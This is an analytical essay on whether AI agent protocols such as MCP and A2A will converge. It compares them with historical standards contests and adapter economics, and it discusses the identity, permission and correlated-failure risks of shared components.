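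MCP's messages are short and its SDKs hide most of the details, so for a beginner today, using it is more like using REST than SOAP. But a protocol can become heavier over time. The "S" in SOAP originally stood for "simple", and the WS-* standards that added complexity addressed real problems for large customers. MCP and A2A will face similar requests for extra security and auditing features. If every developer has to implement all of them, a lighter competitor could become attractive.

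### Chat services that disconnected

The contests described so far ended either in convergence or in the failure of a standard. Convergence can also be undone, as it was in internet chat. XMPP, which began in 1999 as Jabber, is an open protocol for instant messaging. It allows federation, meaning that people with accounts at different providers can message each other, as with email.

Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, on XMPP in 2005 and connected it to other providers' servers the following year. In 2013 it introduced a replacement, Hangouts, that didn't connect to them. Facebook let outside programs use its chat through XMPP for several years and then withdrew the option, but it never allowed full federation. WhatsApp built its service on a modified version of XMPP but accepted messages only from its own users.

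XMPP hadn't failed. Small providers still use it to connect with each other, and Marro and Torr cite it as an example of an open specification that supports a decentralized network. But the large providers had little reason to stay connected to the small ones, as Katz and Shapiro's work would predict.

A2A faces the same risk. If one company's agents came to handle most of the orders between restaurants and suppliers, that company could stop accepting tasks from outside agents, and the Agentic AI Foundation couldn't prevent it. MCP is somewhat safer, because a company that sells access to a tool usually wants as many agents as possible to use it.

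### Which features went with convergence?

People often attribute the success of standards to free licenses, early working code, a neutral host and complementary products that make the standard more useful. The table compares the cases on these four features and then scores MCP and A2A. For railway gauge, "working code" means a working railway.

| Standard | Free to use | Early working code | Neutral host early on | Complementary products | Outcome |
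|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gauge | Yes | Yes | No | Many | Won after about 55 years |
| TCP/IP | Yes | Yes | No | Many | Won after about 20 years |
| OSI | No | Partly | Yes | Some | Lost |
| KQML and FIPA-ACL | Yes | Yes | FIPA only | Few | Little use outside research |
| SOAP and WS-* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many, mostly for large organizations | Lost the public web |
| REST | Yes | Yes | No | Many | Won the public web in about 10 years |
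| XMPP federation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many | Large firms left |
| **MCP** | Yes | Yes | No, only after a year | Many | |
| **A2A** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | |

The neutral host column is surprising because OSI, FIPA, SOAP and XMPP all had a host early, yet none of them kept the position its supporters wanted. Most of the winners succeeded without one. TCP/IP was developed under the US Defense Department, and the American Railway Association endorsed the standard gauge only in 1897, when nearly all the track already matched it. This doesn't mean that neutral hosts do harm, because a standard with no users yet often starts with a formal body, while a successful technology can acquire a host later. MCP acquired its host after it was already successful. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation within months of announcing it, so A2A's host is weaker evidence of demand.

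A free license and working code seem nearly necessary for a standard to win, but they aren't enough, since FIPA-ACL had both and failed. Complementary products distinguish the winners from FIPA more clearly. Railways had connecting lines and TCP/IP had Cisco's equipment, but a FIPA agent had few other useful agents to talk to. MCP does well by this measure because every MCP server is a complementary product. A2A is weaker because it needs companies to run agents that outsiders want to hire.

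Other features were associated with fragmentation. Railways diverged when they served mainly local traffic or profited from blocking their neighbors, and KQML suffered because each project could interpret it differently. MCP is the least exposed to these problems, because most tool providers have some reason to make their tools available to every agent, and a basic tool call leaves little room for differing interpretations. A2A is more exposed to all three. Many companies will delegate mostly to their own agents and those of a few partners, a dominant firm could gain by shutting others out, and A2A's choice of message encodings already leaves room for differing implementations. The record therefore suggests that lasting convergence is more likely for MCP than for A2A, which could plausibly split into regions as the early railways did.

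### How much can these cases prove?

The cases are so few and so different that one can find a pattern in them to support almost any theory. For example, someone who believed that governments choose standards could cite the Defense Department's support for TCP/IP and leave out the Commerce Department's support for OSI. The scores in the table also depend on judgment. REST is a design style with no single specification, so calling it a winning "standard" is generous.

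A list of famous cases also makes convergence look more common than it is, because historians write about contests that mattered, and these usually produced a winner. Far fewer people remember a protocol that three companies used for two years and then dropped, or a market in which several incompatible standards lasted because nobody minded very much.

Even the well-known cases have been reinterpreted. Russell's first article on the OSI contest, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, appeared in 2006 and treated OSI mainly as a contrast to the internet. Veterans of OSI objected, and after interviewing them he wrote a more sympathetic account in 2013. In that account, he says internet engineers in 1992 angrily rejected a plan to base the internet's next addressing system on an OSI protocol because they were prejudiced against OSI. Crocker (2013), who belonged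 to the internet's engineering steering group at the time, replied that the protocol had a reasonable chance until a separate board chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the options, and that they were mostly angry about the board's use of its authority. Both explanations fit the outcome, but they suggest different lessons for the Agentic AI Foundation.

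## Have agent protocols converged so far?

By December 2026, agents had largely converged on MCP for calling tools. A2A had the widest backing for delegating work to other agents, though there was little sign that independent companies used it much with each other. There were still several competing designs for how agents find services and pay for them.

Both protocols moved from a single company to a shared foundation in less than two years. The MCP dates below come from Soria Parra and Delimarsky, and the A2A dates come from Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026).

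| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 25, 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP |
| April 9, 2025 | Google announces A2A |
| June 2025 | Google gives A2A to the Linux Foundation |
| December 9, 2025 | Anthropic gives MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) |
| March 12, 2026 | A2A's developers release version 1.0 |
| July 28, 2026 | MCP's maintainers release its current version |
| August 27, 2026 | A2A's developers announce that AAIF has accepted it |

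### Tools

Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within about a year. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol by the time Anthropic donated it (Soria Parra, 2025, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*). OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote MCP Apps together, an extension that lets a tool show an interactive page inside a chat. Dubach says in *MCP vs A2A in 2026* that direct competitors don't often work together like this.

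A company can support a protocol but hardly use it. The most quoted measure of MCP's use is how often developers and their systems download its SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports 97 million downloads a month in December 2025 and more than 400 million a month by July 2026. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million for the 30 days to November 23. Of the five billion downloads since MCP's release, more than 4.5 billion came in the past year.

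*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 19,388 MCP servers, points out that downloads of server packages measure interest better than use. Adding a server to a coding agent on a new virtual machine usually counts as a download, so a company that sets up 1,000 temporary machines a day could produce 1,000 downloads a day with a single agent. Someone who turns on a ready-made connector in a chatbot produces none, even if they use it every hour.

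Figures for actual tool calls are scarcer, but they also show fast growth. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January. OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's connections to outside tools at the time, so much of this rise may come from changes to one product. The figure is also hard to interpret without January's total. Resend, an email service, did report a total, just over a million calls in a month. That is one call every two or three seconds, a modest load for a web service.

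Railway, which hosts applications, reported more than six times as many daily MCP users in August as in July. At the database company Neon, MCP tool calls have grown by about 14% a week since August, according to *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026). At that rate they double roughly every five weeks.

Resend, Railway and Neon all sell mainly to software developers, who seem to be MCP's heaviest users. *How are AI agents used?* found that IT tools made up 90% of server downloads and 80% of the uses that Smithery, a platform for connecting to MCP servers, recorded between January and August 2025. There is much less evidence about businesses such as restaurants.

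Estimates of the number of servers vary widely. Soria Parra counted 10,000 active servers in December 2025. Padilla confirmed only about 640 on the public internet in July 2026, and his scans varied from 464 servers to 296 within 72 hours. *Ads for Agents* (2026) searched much more widely, trying 332,130 addresses on November 12 and finding 98,542 servers that offered at least one tool. It also found 151,497 packages for servers that run only on the user's own machine. The wider search probably explains most of the gap between 640 and 98,542, since Padilla called his total a conservative lower bound and cited an estimate of 21,000 from May.

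A few MCP servers account for most of the measured downloads. On December 5, 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* covered 78,140 listings, nearly all from the official registry, and had download figures for 24,806 of them. Ten listings accounted for 65% of those downloads, though two of the ten are general-purpose packages that unrelated software also installs. If downloads roughly reflect use, many agents that use MCP also have a server in common.

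### Delegation between agents

Google announced A2A with more than 50 partners. A year later it had more than 150 supporting organizations, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms, and software companies including ServiceNow, Salesforce and SAP backed it. In August 2026 the A2A project still described its support as "over 150 organizations", so the number may have leveled off.

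A2A has also absorbed an earlier competitor, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that this reduced fragmentation, but that it remains unclear how to check agent cards at scale and diagnose failed handovers.

Very few companies offer A2A agents to the public, judging by the agent cards on public websites. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security study, checked 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

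Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched a more promising group, companies that already offer programming interfaces to outsiders. In July 2026, Lane checked 22,341 web hosts and found 65 providers with a card. Only ten cards passed every check, but that number is probably too low. Lane failed some cards for containing a field called `supportedInterfaces`, which Rijo lists among a card's main fields. Lane expected a field from version 0.3 instead, so some of the failed cards may have been correct under version 1.0.

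A later count by the same project, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, found 421 providers with a card, 258 of which passed. The project's website still describes the format as "fragmenting faster than it is spreading", but the share of cards that passed had risen from 15% to 61%. Some of the growth may come from adding more companies to the catalogue. The continued use of old versions is a more convincing sign of fragmentation. Of the 13 passing providers that offer the most skills, nine declare version 0.3 and only four version 1.0. Ghumare explains that version 1.0 changed the format of the messages. For example, a program written to check for the task state "working" now receives "TASK_STATE_WORKING".

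Public cards don't show A2A use inside a company or between partners, who can exchange cards privately. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes one such case. Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant out of several specialist agents and later had to run three of them as separate programs. It connected them through A2A to avoid designing its own interface for each. The engineers would choose A2A again, though they found that it didn't pass on the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. No scan of public websites would find this system, and there could be thousands like it.

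The figure that "only 5 of 22 AI firms" use A2A is easy to repeat but weakly supported. It seems to come from a picture caption in Rijo's November 2026 article on the protocol. The caption doesn't name the 22 firms or define "use", which could mean anything from selling a product that supports A2A to exchanging tasks with other companies every day. Dubach found a similar problem with a popular claim that MCP makes deploying agents 40–60% faster, which he could not trace to any survey, case study or named company.

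Some companies use MCP for communication between independent agents, which A2A was designed to handle. Rijo reports that the example agents from IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, mainly use MCP when an advertiser's agent negotiates with a publisher's agent, and keep A2A for conversational questions. Lane also found agent cards that lead to MCP servers, including one from the software company Pydantic. Lane thinks companies publish the cards because there is no other well-known way to tell agents what a company offers. If so, the agent card could become a standard even if A2A doesn't.

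### AAIF's membership

The Agentic AI Foundation had fewer than 40 members when it launched in December 2025 and more than 250 by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). On October 22, the foundation announced that it had reached 305 members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Its main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

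This growth shows how many organizations want to influence agent standards or keep up with them, not how many use the protocols. The new members in October included the Gates Foundation, a charity, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. Both have good reasons to follow the work even if they never run an A2A agent.

AAIF also hosts only some of the protocols agents need. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists ten projects, including MCP, A2A and a format for giving instructions to coding agents. None is a dedicated protocol for discovery or payments, the areas where companies still offer the most competing designs.

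### Discovery

An agent that already knows a supplier can fetch the supplier's agent card directly. To find a new supplier, it needs something like a search engine or a directory.

The newest proposal is Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which came out in the summer of 2026. People at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wrote it, and contributors include Cisco, Nvidia, Salesforce and ServiceNow. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) points out that so many companies want to be involved because control over how agents find services brings influence over which services they find. A company that runs a popular directory could rank its own customers first, much as a search engine could.

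ARD has several alternatives. AGNTCY, which Cisco started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, covers both discovery and identity. The Agent Network Protocol is a separate set of protocols for connecting agents. The Agent Transport Protocol would move agents' traffic off HTTP, the web's basic protocol, which the others rely on. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler file that lists a website's rules for agents and the addresses of any MCP servers, A2A agents or ordinary interfaces it offers.

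These designs are less separate than they look, because many of the same companies back several of them. Google started A2A, helped write ARD and is listed among the early members of AGNTCY, which supports both A2A and MCP. Cisco started AGNTCY, contributed to ARD and supports A2A. A large company can assign a few engineers to each project and wait to see which one succeeds, so being listed as a supporter does not commit it to using the protocol. Lists of protocols can also exaggerate the competition. Branscombe's list, for example, includes IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which has already merged into A2A.

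### Shopping, payments and advertising

At least two protocols let an agent shop on a customer's behalf: Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. These compete more directly than MCP and A2A do, because a shop could use either one to sell the same goods to the same customer. Google and OpenAI each run a popular assistant, so either could encourage shops to adopt its protocol by sending them customers. That makes both companies sponsors in Katz and Shapiro's sense.

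Payment protocols overlap less. More than 60 organizations supported Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in April 2026. AP2 works with UCP through an extension that records cryptographic evidence that the customer agreed to a purchase. The other main design, x402 from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, suits very small payments for individual requests. One seller in the catalogue of agent cards charges as little as a tenth of a cent.

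AgentMarketIndex lists 136,559 services that accept x402, far more than its 78,140 MCP servers. But it has no payment receipts for any service in its catalogue, so the listings don't show whether anybody buys from them.

*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* pairs MCP with x402 and A2A with AP2, but sellers don't always follow these pairings. Coin Railz, for instance, publishes an A2A agent card but takes payment through x402. This helps buyers' agents, since a company that prefers one payment method can still choose its other protocols freely.

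Advertising also has two rival protocols, AAMP and AdCP. They overlap on 13 functions, according to an IAB Tech Lab official quoted in *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says* (Rijo, 2026). A month later, Jochen Schlosser, the technology chief of the advertising company Adform, said that neither was running at scale. He estimates in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) that custom connections for advertising deals take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. If each protocol took 50 days, supporting both would take 100, still far fewer than custom connections, so the industry could keep two standards for a long time.

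The contest in advertising is mostly over how to describe and carry out deals. IAB Tech Lab's example agents still send their messages through MCP and A2A, much as hospitals' agents could send medical records over MCP.

### Chinese companies

At least some Chinese companies are joining the existing set of protocols, though they could have built a separate one. Ant Group, the company behind the payment service Alipay, became an AAIF member in October 2026 and said it would contribute to communication between agents and to tasks that users authorize across several systems.

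In November, CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (roughly, "MCP and A2A alone can't support 100,000 agents", 2026), a Chinese trade press article, treated MCP and A2A as the two protocols that determine how a company's agents connect. It calls for better identity checks, data and management on top of the two protocols and doesn't propose Chinese replacements. However, nearly all the experts it quotes work for American or European companies, so it provides little evidence of what China's own platforms use. A large Chinese platform could also support MCP for foreign tools and keep a private protocol for services inside its own app.

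### Settled layers or a land grab

Some observers think the main contest is over because the protocols do different jobs. Xiong and colleagues describe them as layers of a single stack, and the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) makes the same argument about MCP and A2A. Several companies have acted as if this were true. OpenAI and Google built a competitor's protocol into their main products, and IBM gave up its own. But people who hold this view often stand to gain from it. Seven of the eight researchers on Xiong's paper work for Microsoft, which backs AAIF. AAIF wants companies to adopt both protocols it hosts.

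David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that companies are still in a "land grab" because the technology is so new. The number of discovery protocols supports his view, as does the contest between Google's and OpenAI's shopping protocols. His description fits tool protocols much less well, because no rival has anything close to MCP's support.

The two views differ most over A2A. If A2A has its own layer, its use should grow as companies deploy more agents that need to work with outsiders. If the boundaries are still open, MCP could take over most of A2A's work, because a company can offer its agent to others as an MCP tool. A restaurant's agent would then ask a supplier's agent for a quote the same way it checks its own stock.

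The best evidence would be the number of tasks that pass between agents belonging to different companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could count these tasks on their cloud platforms without publishing their contents. If A2A's share of these tasks held steady as the total grew, that would support the idea of separate layers. If companies increasingly reached each other's agents through MCP, A2A would look more like a protocol for use within a company. AAIF membership and SDK downloads can't distinguish these outcomes, since both could keep rising in either case.

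Knowing which protocols companies stop supporting would also help. A company can add a protocol to its list of supported standards with little effort, but if it abandons one that engineers spent a year building, it usually expects another to win. If ARD's backers closed their other discovery projects, for example, that would be better evidence of convergence than ten more supporters for each project.

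For shopping, the most useful test of convergence is whether assistants accept other companies' protocols. If ChatGPT will buy from a shop that supports only Google's protocol, and Gemini will buy from one that supports only OpenAI's, a shop can support either. If each assistant accepts only its own company's protocol, most shops will have to support both, and each company can set the terms on which shops reach its users.

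## Could agents that translate for themselves make a common protocol unnecessary?

The case for convergence depends on incompatible systems being expensive to connect. AI models may remove much of that expense by writing the connecting code. If they do this well enough, a restaurant's agent could deal with any supplier, even if the two used different protocols. This is probably the best argument against expecting agents to settle on a few common protocols.

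### What adapters do to a standards contest

An adapter, which economists usually call a converter, translates between two protocols. It makes the smaller protocol more attractive, because people who choose it can still reach everyone on the larger one.

In the earlier example, a developer valued protocol A at 10 and protocol B at 12, and each existing user added 0.1. If A has 100 users and B has 20, A is worth 20 to the developer and B is worth 14. Now suppose everyone has a free adapter that preserves 90% of the benefit, so each user of the other protocol adds 0.09. A is then worth 21.8 and B 23, so the developer chooses B. In Arthur's model, such adapters would raise the lead needed for lock-in from 20 users to 200, and with perfect adapters the market would never lock in.

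Farrell and Saloner (1992), in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, found that markets without adapters are often inefficient but that adapters can make matters worse. *Markets for Adapters and Add-ons* explains that some people will buy an inferior technology plus an imperfect adapter, even though the better technology would do more for other users. If A led by 150 users in the example, the developer would gain 0.5 by choosing B, but the other users would lose 1.5 in total because more of them would have to reach this developer through an adapter.

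Somebody also has to pay for the adapter, and if it works in both directions, each side would rather the other bought it. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1993) models a market in which a new technology gradually overtakes an old one. When the old technology's users end up paying, they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone. Their wait is proportional to the adapter's cost, so if AI cut the cost by 90%, it would cut the wait by 90% too.

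Farrell and Saloner also found that the only supplier of a technology may want to make conversion costly. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives the example of Atari, which built a converter so its customers could play Nintendo games. Nintendo blocked it by asserting its rights over an encryption chip in each new game. In the model in *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, however, rivals agree to offer cheap converters unless network effects are very large.

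Flash memory cards provide some evidence. Liu, Kemerer and colleagues studied US sales of six incompatible card formats from January 2003 to August 2006 in *Standards Competition in the Presence of Digital Conversion Technology*. People could move photos between formats with a multi-slot card reader. The leading formats sold for higher prices because they were popular, but this advantage shrank as the readers spread. Wider use of the readers was also associated with a market less concentrated in a few formats.

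Card readers may have slowed convergence on a single memory card format, but they didn't stop it. Secure Digital rose from 27% of the cards sold in 2003 to just over half in the first eight months of 2006. Liu and colleagues, who reported these figures, saw little sign that the market was consolidating, but the figures suggest it was.

### Agents as universal adapters

Marro and Torr argue that AI agents make adapters so easy to build that closed platforms will lose much of their ability to lock users in. An agent can work out that `qty` in one data format means the same as `amount` in another, and write a program to convert between them. That program can run many times without the model. If a service has no interface for programs, an agent can click through its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of such tasks, the best agents' score rose from about 9% in March 2023 to 72% in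 January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

Marro and Torr expect agents that translate for themselves to weaken network effects, because people could switch services without losing their data or contacts. A restaurant's agent could collect prices from a supplier's website even if the supplier didn't support MCP.

But website owners can resist. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of nonsense pages. Marro and Torr also accept that lock-in could reappear among the agents. If most customers reached shops through one company's agent, that company could demand better terms from the shops or favor its commercial partners.

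Easy translation also helps companies join a common protocol. A model that can write an adapter for an old inventory system can also turn that system into an MCP server. The owner then has one connection to test and maintain, and every agent that supports MCP can use it. If each customer's agent writes its own adapter instead, the owner has much less control over how customers use the system. Most companies that want agents as customers would probably prefer the MCP server.

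### Agora

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa et al., October 2024) describes Agora, a system in which agents can design their own protocols. The paper appeared a month before Anthropic released MCP. Natural language can express almost anything, but it is ambiguous, and running a model for every message is expensive. A fixed format is cheap to run but covers only what its designers anticipated. Agora's agents therefore use natural language for rare exchanges and fixed formats, including existing standards where available, for frequent ones.

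In the first demonstration, one agent managed bookings for guided tours in London and another provided weather forecasts. At first the tour agent requested each forecast in English, and the weather agent's model read the request, searched a database and wrote a reply. To save money, the agents then negotiated a format in which a request contained a location and a date, and the answer contained the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimeters and one of four descriptions, such as "sunny". Each agent's model wrote a program to handle its side, so later requests didn't need a model. If a program fails, Agora's agents can go back to natural language.

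Agents write the agreed format into a protocol document, a plain-text description with everything another agent needs to use it. They identify the document by its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is altered. Each message contains this hash, the content and a list of places to download the document. Two agents that have never met can therefore use a format that others negotiated, without a central body having to number or approve it.

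Negotiating the weather format and writing the programs cost 4.3 cents, while an exchange in natural language cost 2 cents on average, so the format paid for itself by the third exchange. In a larger demonstration, 85 assistant agents sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. The agents ran on three different models. The requests cost $36.23 with natural language alone and $7.67 with Agora.

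These savings are relative to using natural language for everything, which few companies would do for frequent requests. The demonstration didn't compare Agora with a standard that developers had already built into the agents. It also didn't test how agents would deal with strangers, because the researchers set up the connections and told the agents which address belonged to which service. The prices are now two years old, but a fixed program should still cost less to run than a model.

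Companies have since mostly adopted MCP and A2A, whose formats people wrote in advance. Agora's lead designer, Samuele Marro, now supports shared protocols too. In a more recent paper, he and Torr encourage developers to take part in standards bodies and recommend adapters between MCP and A2A in case the protocols fragment.

Agora greatly reduces what everyone has to agree on, but it still depends on a small common protocol. Every agent has to send messages over the web in the same basic format, with the hash, the content and the list of sources in the right places.

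### Agreement without a committee

Agents that negotiate their own formats may still converge on shared ones. In Agora's larger demonstration, agents shared their protocol documents and increasingly agreed on which one to use for a given task.

*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes an experiment in which Ashery and colleagues saw a simpler kind of convergence. They had small populations of AI agents play the "naming game". In each round, two randomly selected agents independently chose a word from a short list, and received a reward if their words matched or a penalty if they didn't. After many rounds, the whole population settled on the same word, although the agents had only interacted in pairs.

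The populations sometimes settled on a word that a single agent would have been unlikely to choose. Ashery and colleagues call this "collective bias". If it also occurs with protocols, a developer couldn't predict a group's convention just by testing one agent.

The naming game resembles choosing a protocol because the main benefit comes from choosing what others choose. But it leaves out most of what makes protocols difficult. The agents picked from a list and didn't have to design anything. They also learned immediately whether they had matched, whereas two companies can exchange messages for weeks before they notice they mean different things by "delivery date". And no agent gained from keeping others out, as a dominant company might.

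Random pairing also helps a single convention spread. Real companies deal repeatedly with the same few partners, so they could end up with several local conventions, as the early railways did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can agree without a standards body, but weak evidence that they would all agree on the same protocol.

### Meaning and maintenance

An adapter can convert a message correctly without ensuring that both sides understand it the same way. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield the customer meant. An adapter could rename the field `destination` to `arrival_city` without resolving the ambiguity.

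Meaning can change between agents even with a common protocol, but an adapter adds another place where this can happen. Marro and Torr warn that agents may match the wrong fields or omit important ones, which can silently corrupt data. Suppose a supplier quotes prices per case and the adapter puts them into a field for prices per pound. Every message would still be valid, so the restaurant might not notice the error until the invoice arrives.

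According to Yuan and colleagues, developers often handle meaning in prompts, wrappers and application-specific code, which creates hidden maintenance work. These fixes may work in one system but are hard to extend to many. For example, five protocols need ten two-way adapters to connect every pair. If each protocol releases two new versions a year, and each release affects four adapters, developers have to check 40 adapter updates a year. Translating everything through one shared format would reduce this to five adapters and ten updates, but that format would itself be a common standard.

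AI can do much of this translation if it notices when a service changes. Marro and Torr point out that a small change to a website or its responses can break a connection in ways that are hard to diagnose. They suggest that service providers publish machine-readable lists of changes, and that every AI-written adapter include its version and a record of how it was made. A broken adapter usually affects fewer agents than a flaw in a common protocol, though adapters written by the same model could share a mistake.

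Converters can cause trouble, as older software shows. Device drivers, for example, translate between a computer's operating system and hardware such as printers, and Farrell and Simcoe report a widespread belief that they cause more system failures than anything else. They conclude that a dedicated standard may work better than converters for heavily used connections, where speed and scale matter. Agora's design likewise favors existing standards for the most frequent messages.

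### Identity, permission and liability

Suppose a supplier's agent receives a perfectly translated order for 200 pounds of salmon, to be charged to a restaurant's account. The agent still needs to know whether the sender represents the restaurant and whether the restaurant authorized the sender to spend that much. Better translation can't establish either, because any sender can claim to have permission. The supplier needs evidence it can check, such as a digital signature, and it has to trust whoever vouches for the signer.

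Adapters are poorly suited to carrying this evidence. A digital signature normally covers the exact text of a message, so an adapter that rewrites the text invalidates the signature. The adapter could attach the original message, but then the supplier's agent would have to understand the original format. Or it could sign the new message itself, but then the supplier would have to trust the adapter. Anyone who took control of a widely trusted adapter could place orders in the name of every restaurant that used it.

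Marro and Torr recognize this problem and call for identity systems for agents and signed documents that state what an agent may access, how often, and whether it may delegate its authority. Software would check each action against the document before allowing it. But companies would have to interpret these documents the same way. If a restaurant permits "$500 of purchases", the supplier needs to know whether the limit applies to each order or each day. Even the leading proposal for universal adapters therefore depends on a new standard for permissions.

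Many companies on the web have adopted the same standards for identity and permission while keeping different formats for the data itself. Marro and Torr mention two of these standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which let people sign in to one service with an account from another, or give an app access to their data without sharing a password. Agents could do the same, with many message formats and only a few ways to prove identity and permission.

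Translation also doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake. If an adapter turns an order for 20 pounds into one for 20 cases, the restaurant, the supplier and the adapter's developer may all blame each other. A common specification would at least help them work out whose software violated it. Agora's protocol documents could provide some of that help, because the hash shows that both agents referred to the same text. The parties would still need a contract or a court to determine who pays.

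Adapters will probably replace standards for rare exchanges and old systems, where agreeing on a format isn't worth the effort. They are less likely to displace MCP, which most tools already support and which is easy to add. They could matter more for A2A, because groups of companies could keep their own ways of delegating work and still deal with outsiders. But those outsiders would have to accept the group's credentials, so companies would still need to agree on how to verify identity and permission. Similarly, a shop's agent could easily translate the price and delivery address in a Google AP2 order, but it would still have to recognize AP2's evidence that the customer had agreed to pay.

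## When does sharing a component make failures happen together?

Agents that converge on MCP, or on one way to prove identity, share a component that may have a flaw. Sharing it doesn't in itself change how many agents fail on average. But instead of a few agents failing every day, none may fail for years and then many may fail at once. Whether that is worse depends on how much harm each additional failure does, and on whether another agent was supposed to take over when one failed.

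### The average and the spread

Suppose N agents each fail on a given day with probability p. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the agents have in common. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, is

Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between any two agents' failures. At r = 0 the agents fail independently, and at r = 1 they always fail together. Each agent has N − 1 others that could fail on the same day, so in a large group even a small r makes a big difference.

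With 1,000 agents and p = 0.01, an average of ten agents fail per day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, so most days bring between 7 and 13 failures. The standard deviation rises to about 10 at r = 0.01 and about 32 at r = 0.1. With a correlation of 0.1, when one agent has failed, the probability that any other agent has also failed is about 11% instead of 1%.

Even if a company knows the correlation between its agents' failures, it can't tell how bad its worst day could be. In one group of 1,000 agents, a shared fault might stop all of them about one day in 1,000, while about nine fail for unrelated reasons on every other day. Another group might have no failures on ten days out of 11 and about 109 on the eleventh. Both groups average about ten failures a day with a correlation of about 0.1, but only the first has days when all 1,000 agents fail.

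If every failure causes the same loss, correlation doesn't affect the expected total loss. But some losses grow faster than the number of failures. When ten restaurants' ordering agents fail, the suppliers can take their orders by phone. When 1,000 fail on the same morning, the suppliers can't answer all the calls, and the same few engineers have to repair everything. If the loss equals the square of the number of failures, the expected loss is the square of the average number of failures plus the variance. That is about 110 for independent agents and about 1,100 at r = 0.1.

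Correlation can also help when every agent in a chain has to work. Suppose a job passes through 100 agents and fails if any of them does. If each fails independently with probability 0.01, the job fails 63% of the time. If they only fail together, it fails 1% of the time. Correlation is harmful in a group whose members are supposed to replace each other.

### Backups with the same weakness

Nuclear engineers were among the first to study this problem, because reactors depend on backups. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, trace the first guideline on modeling such failures to a reactor safety study from 1975. One of the simplest methods, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each system's failures also hit its backup, while the rest are independent. Both systems then fail with probability

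βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose a restaurant buys two ordering agents from different companies, and each is down one day in 100. If their failures were independent, both would be down on the same day with probability 0.0001, or about once in 27 years. Now suppose a tenth of each agent's failures come from an SDK that both agents use. The shared failures contribute 0.001 and the independent ones 0.009² = 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. The restaurant would then lose both agents about once every two and a half years.

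Adding a third agent with the same SDK would only reduce the probability of losing every agent from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Two agents would each have to fail about a tenth as often to bring it back to 0.0001, if a tenth of their failures were still shared. Improving only the SDK would be harder, because it would have to fail about a fiftieth as often. If it failed a tenth as often, the probability of losing both agents would still be 0.00018.

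A shared component can therefore make each agent more reliable but make both more likely to fail at once. Suppose the two companies wrote their own code, and each agent failed independently with probability 0.01. They then adopt a well-tested SDK that reduces this to 0.002, but half of each agent's remaining failures now affect both agents. Each agent fails a fifth as often, but the probability that both fail at once rises tenfold, from 0.0001 to about 0.001. The change helps a restaurant that uses only one agent but hurts one that relies on the other as a backup.

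Copies of a system protect against some faults but not others. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this for models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. If k banks each train a model on independent data, and each model is wrong about a certain applicant with probability q, all k models are wrong with probability qᵏ. For three banks and q = 0.1, that is one in 1,000.

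If the banks share a dataset, whether their models fail together depends on where the errors come from. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for certain learning methods, retraining on the same data quickly reduces the chance that every model makes the errors caused by random choices during training. But if the dataset contains nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, every model may reject that group however often the banks retrain, and only more independent data can help. Similarly, running a second copy of an SDK on another computer protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the code.

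### Failures that spread

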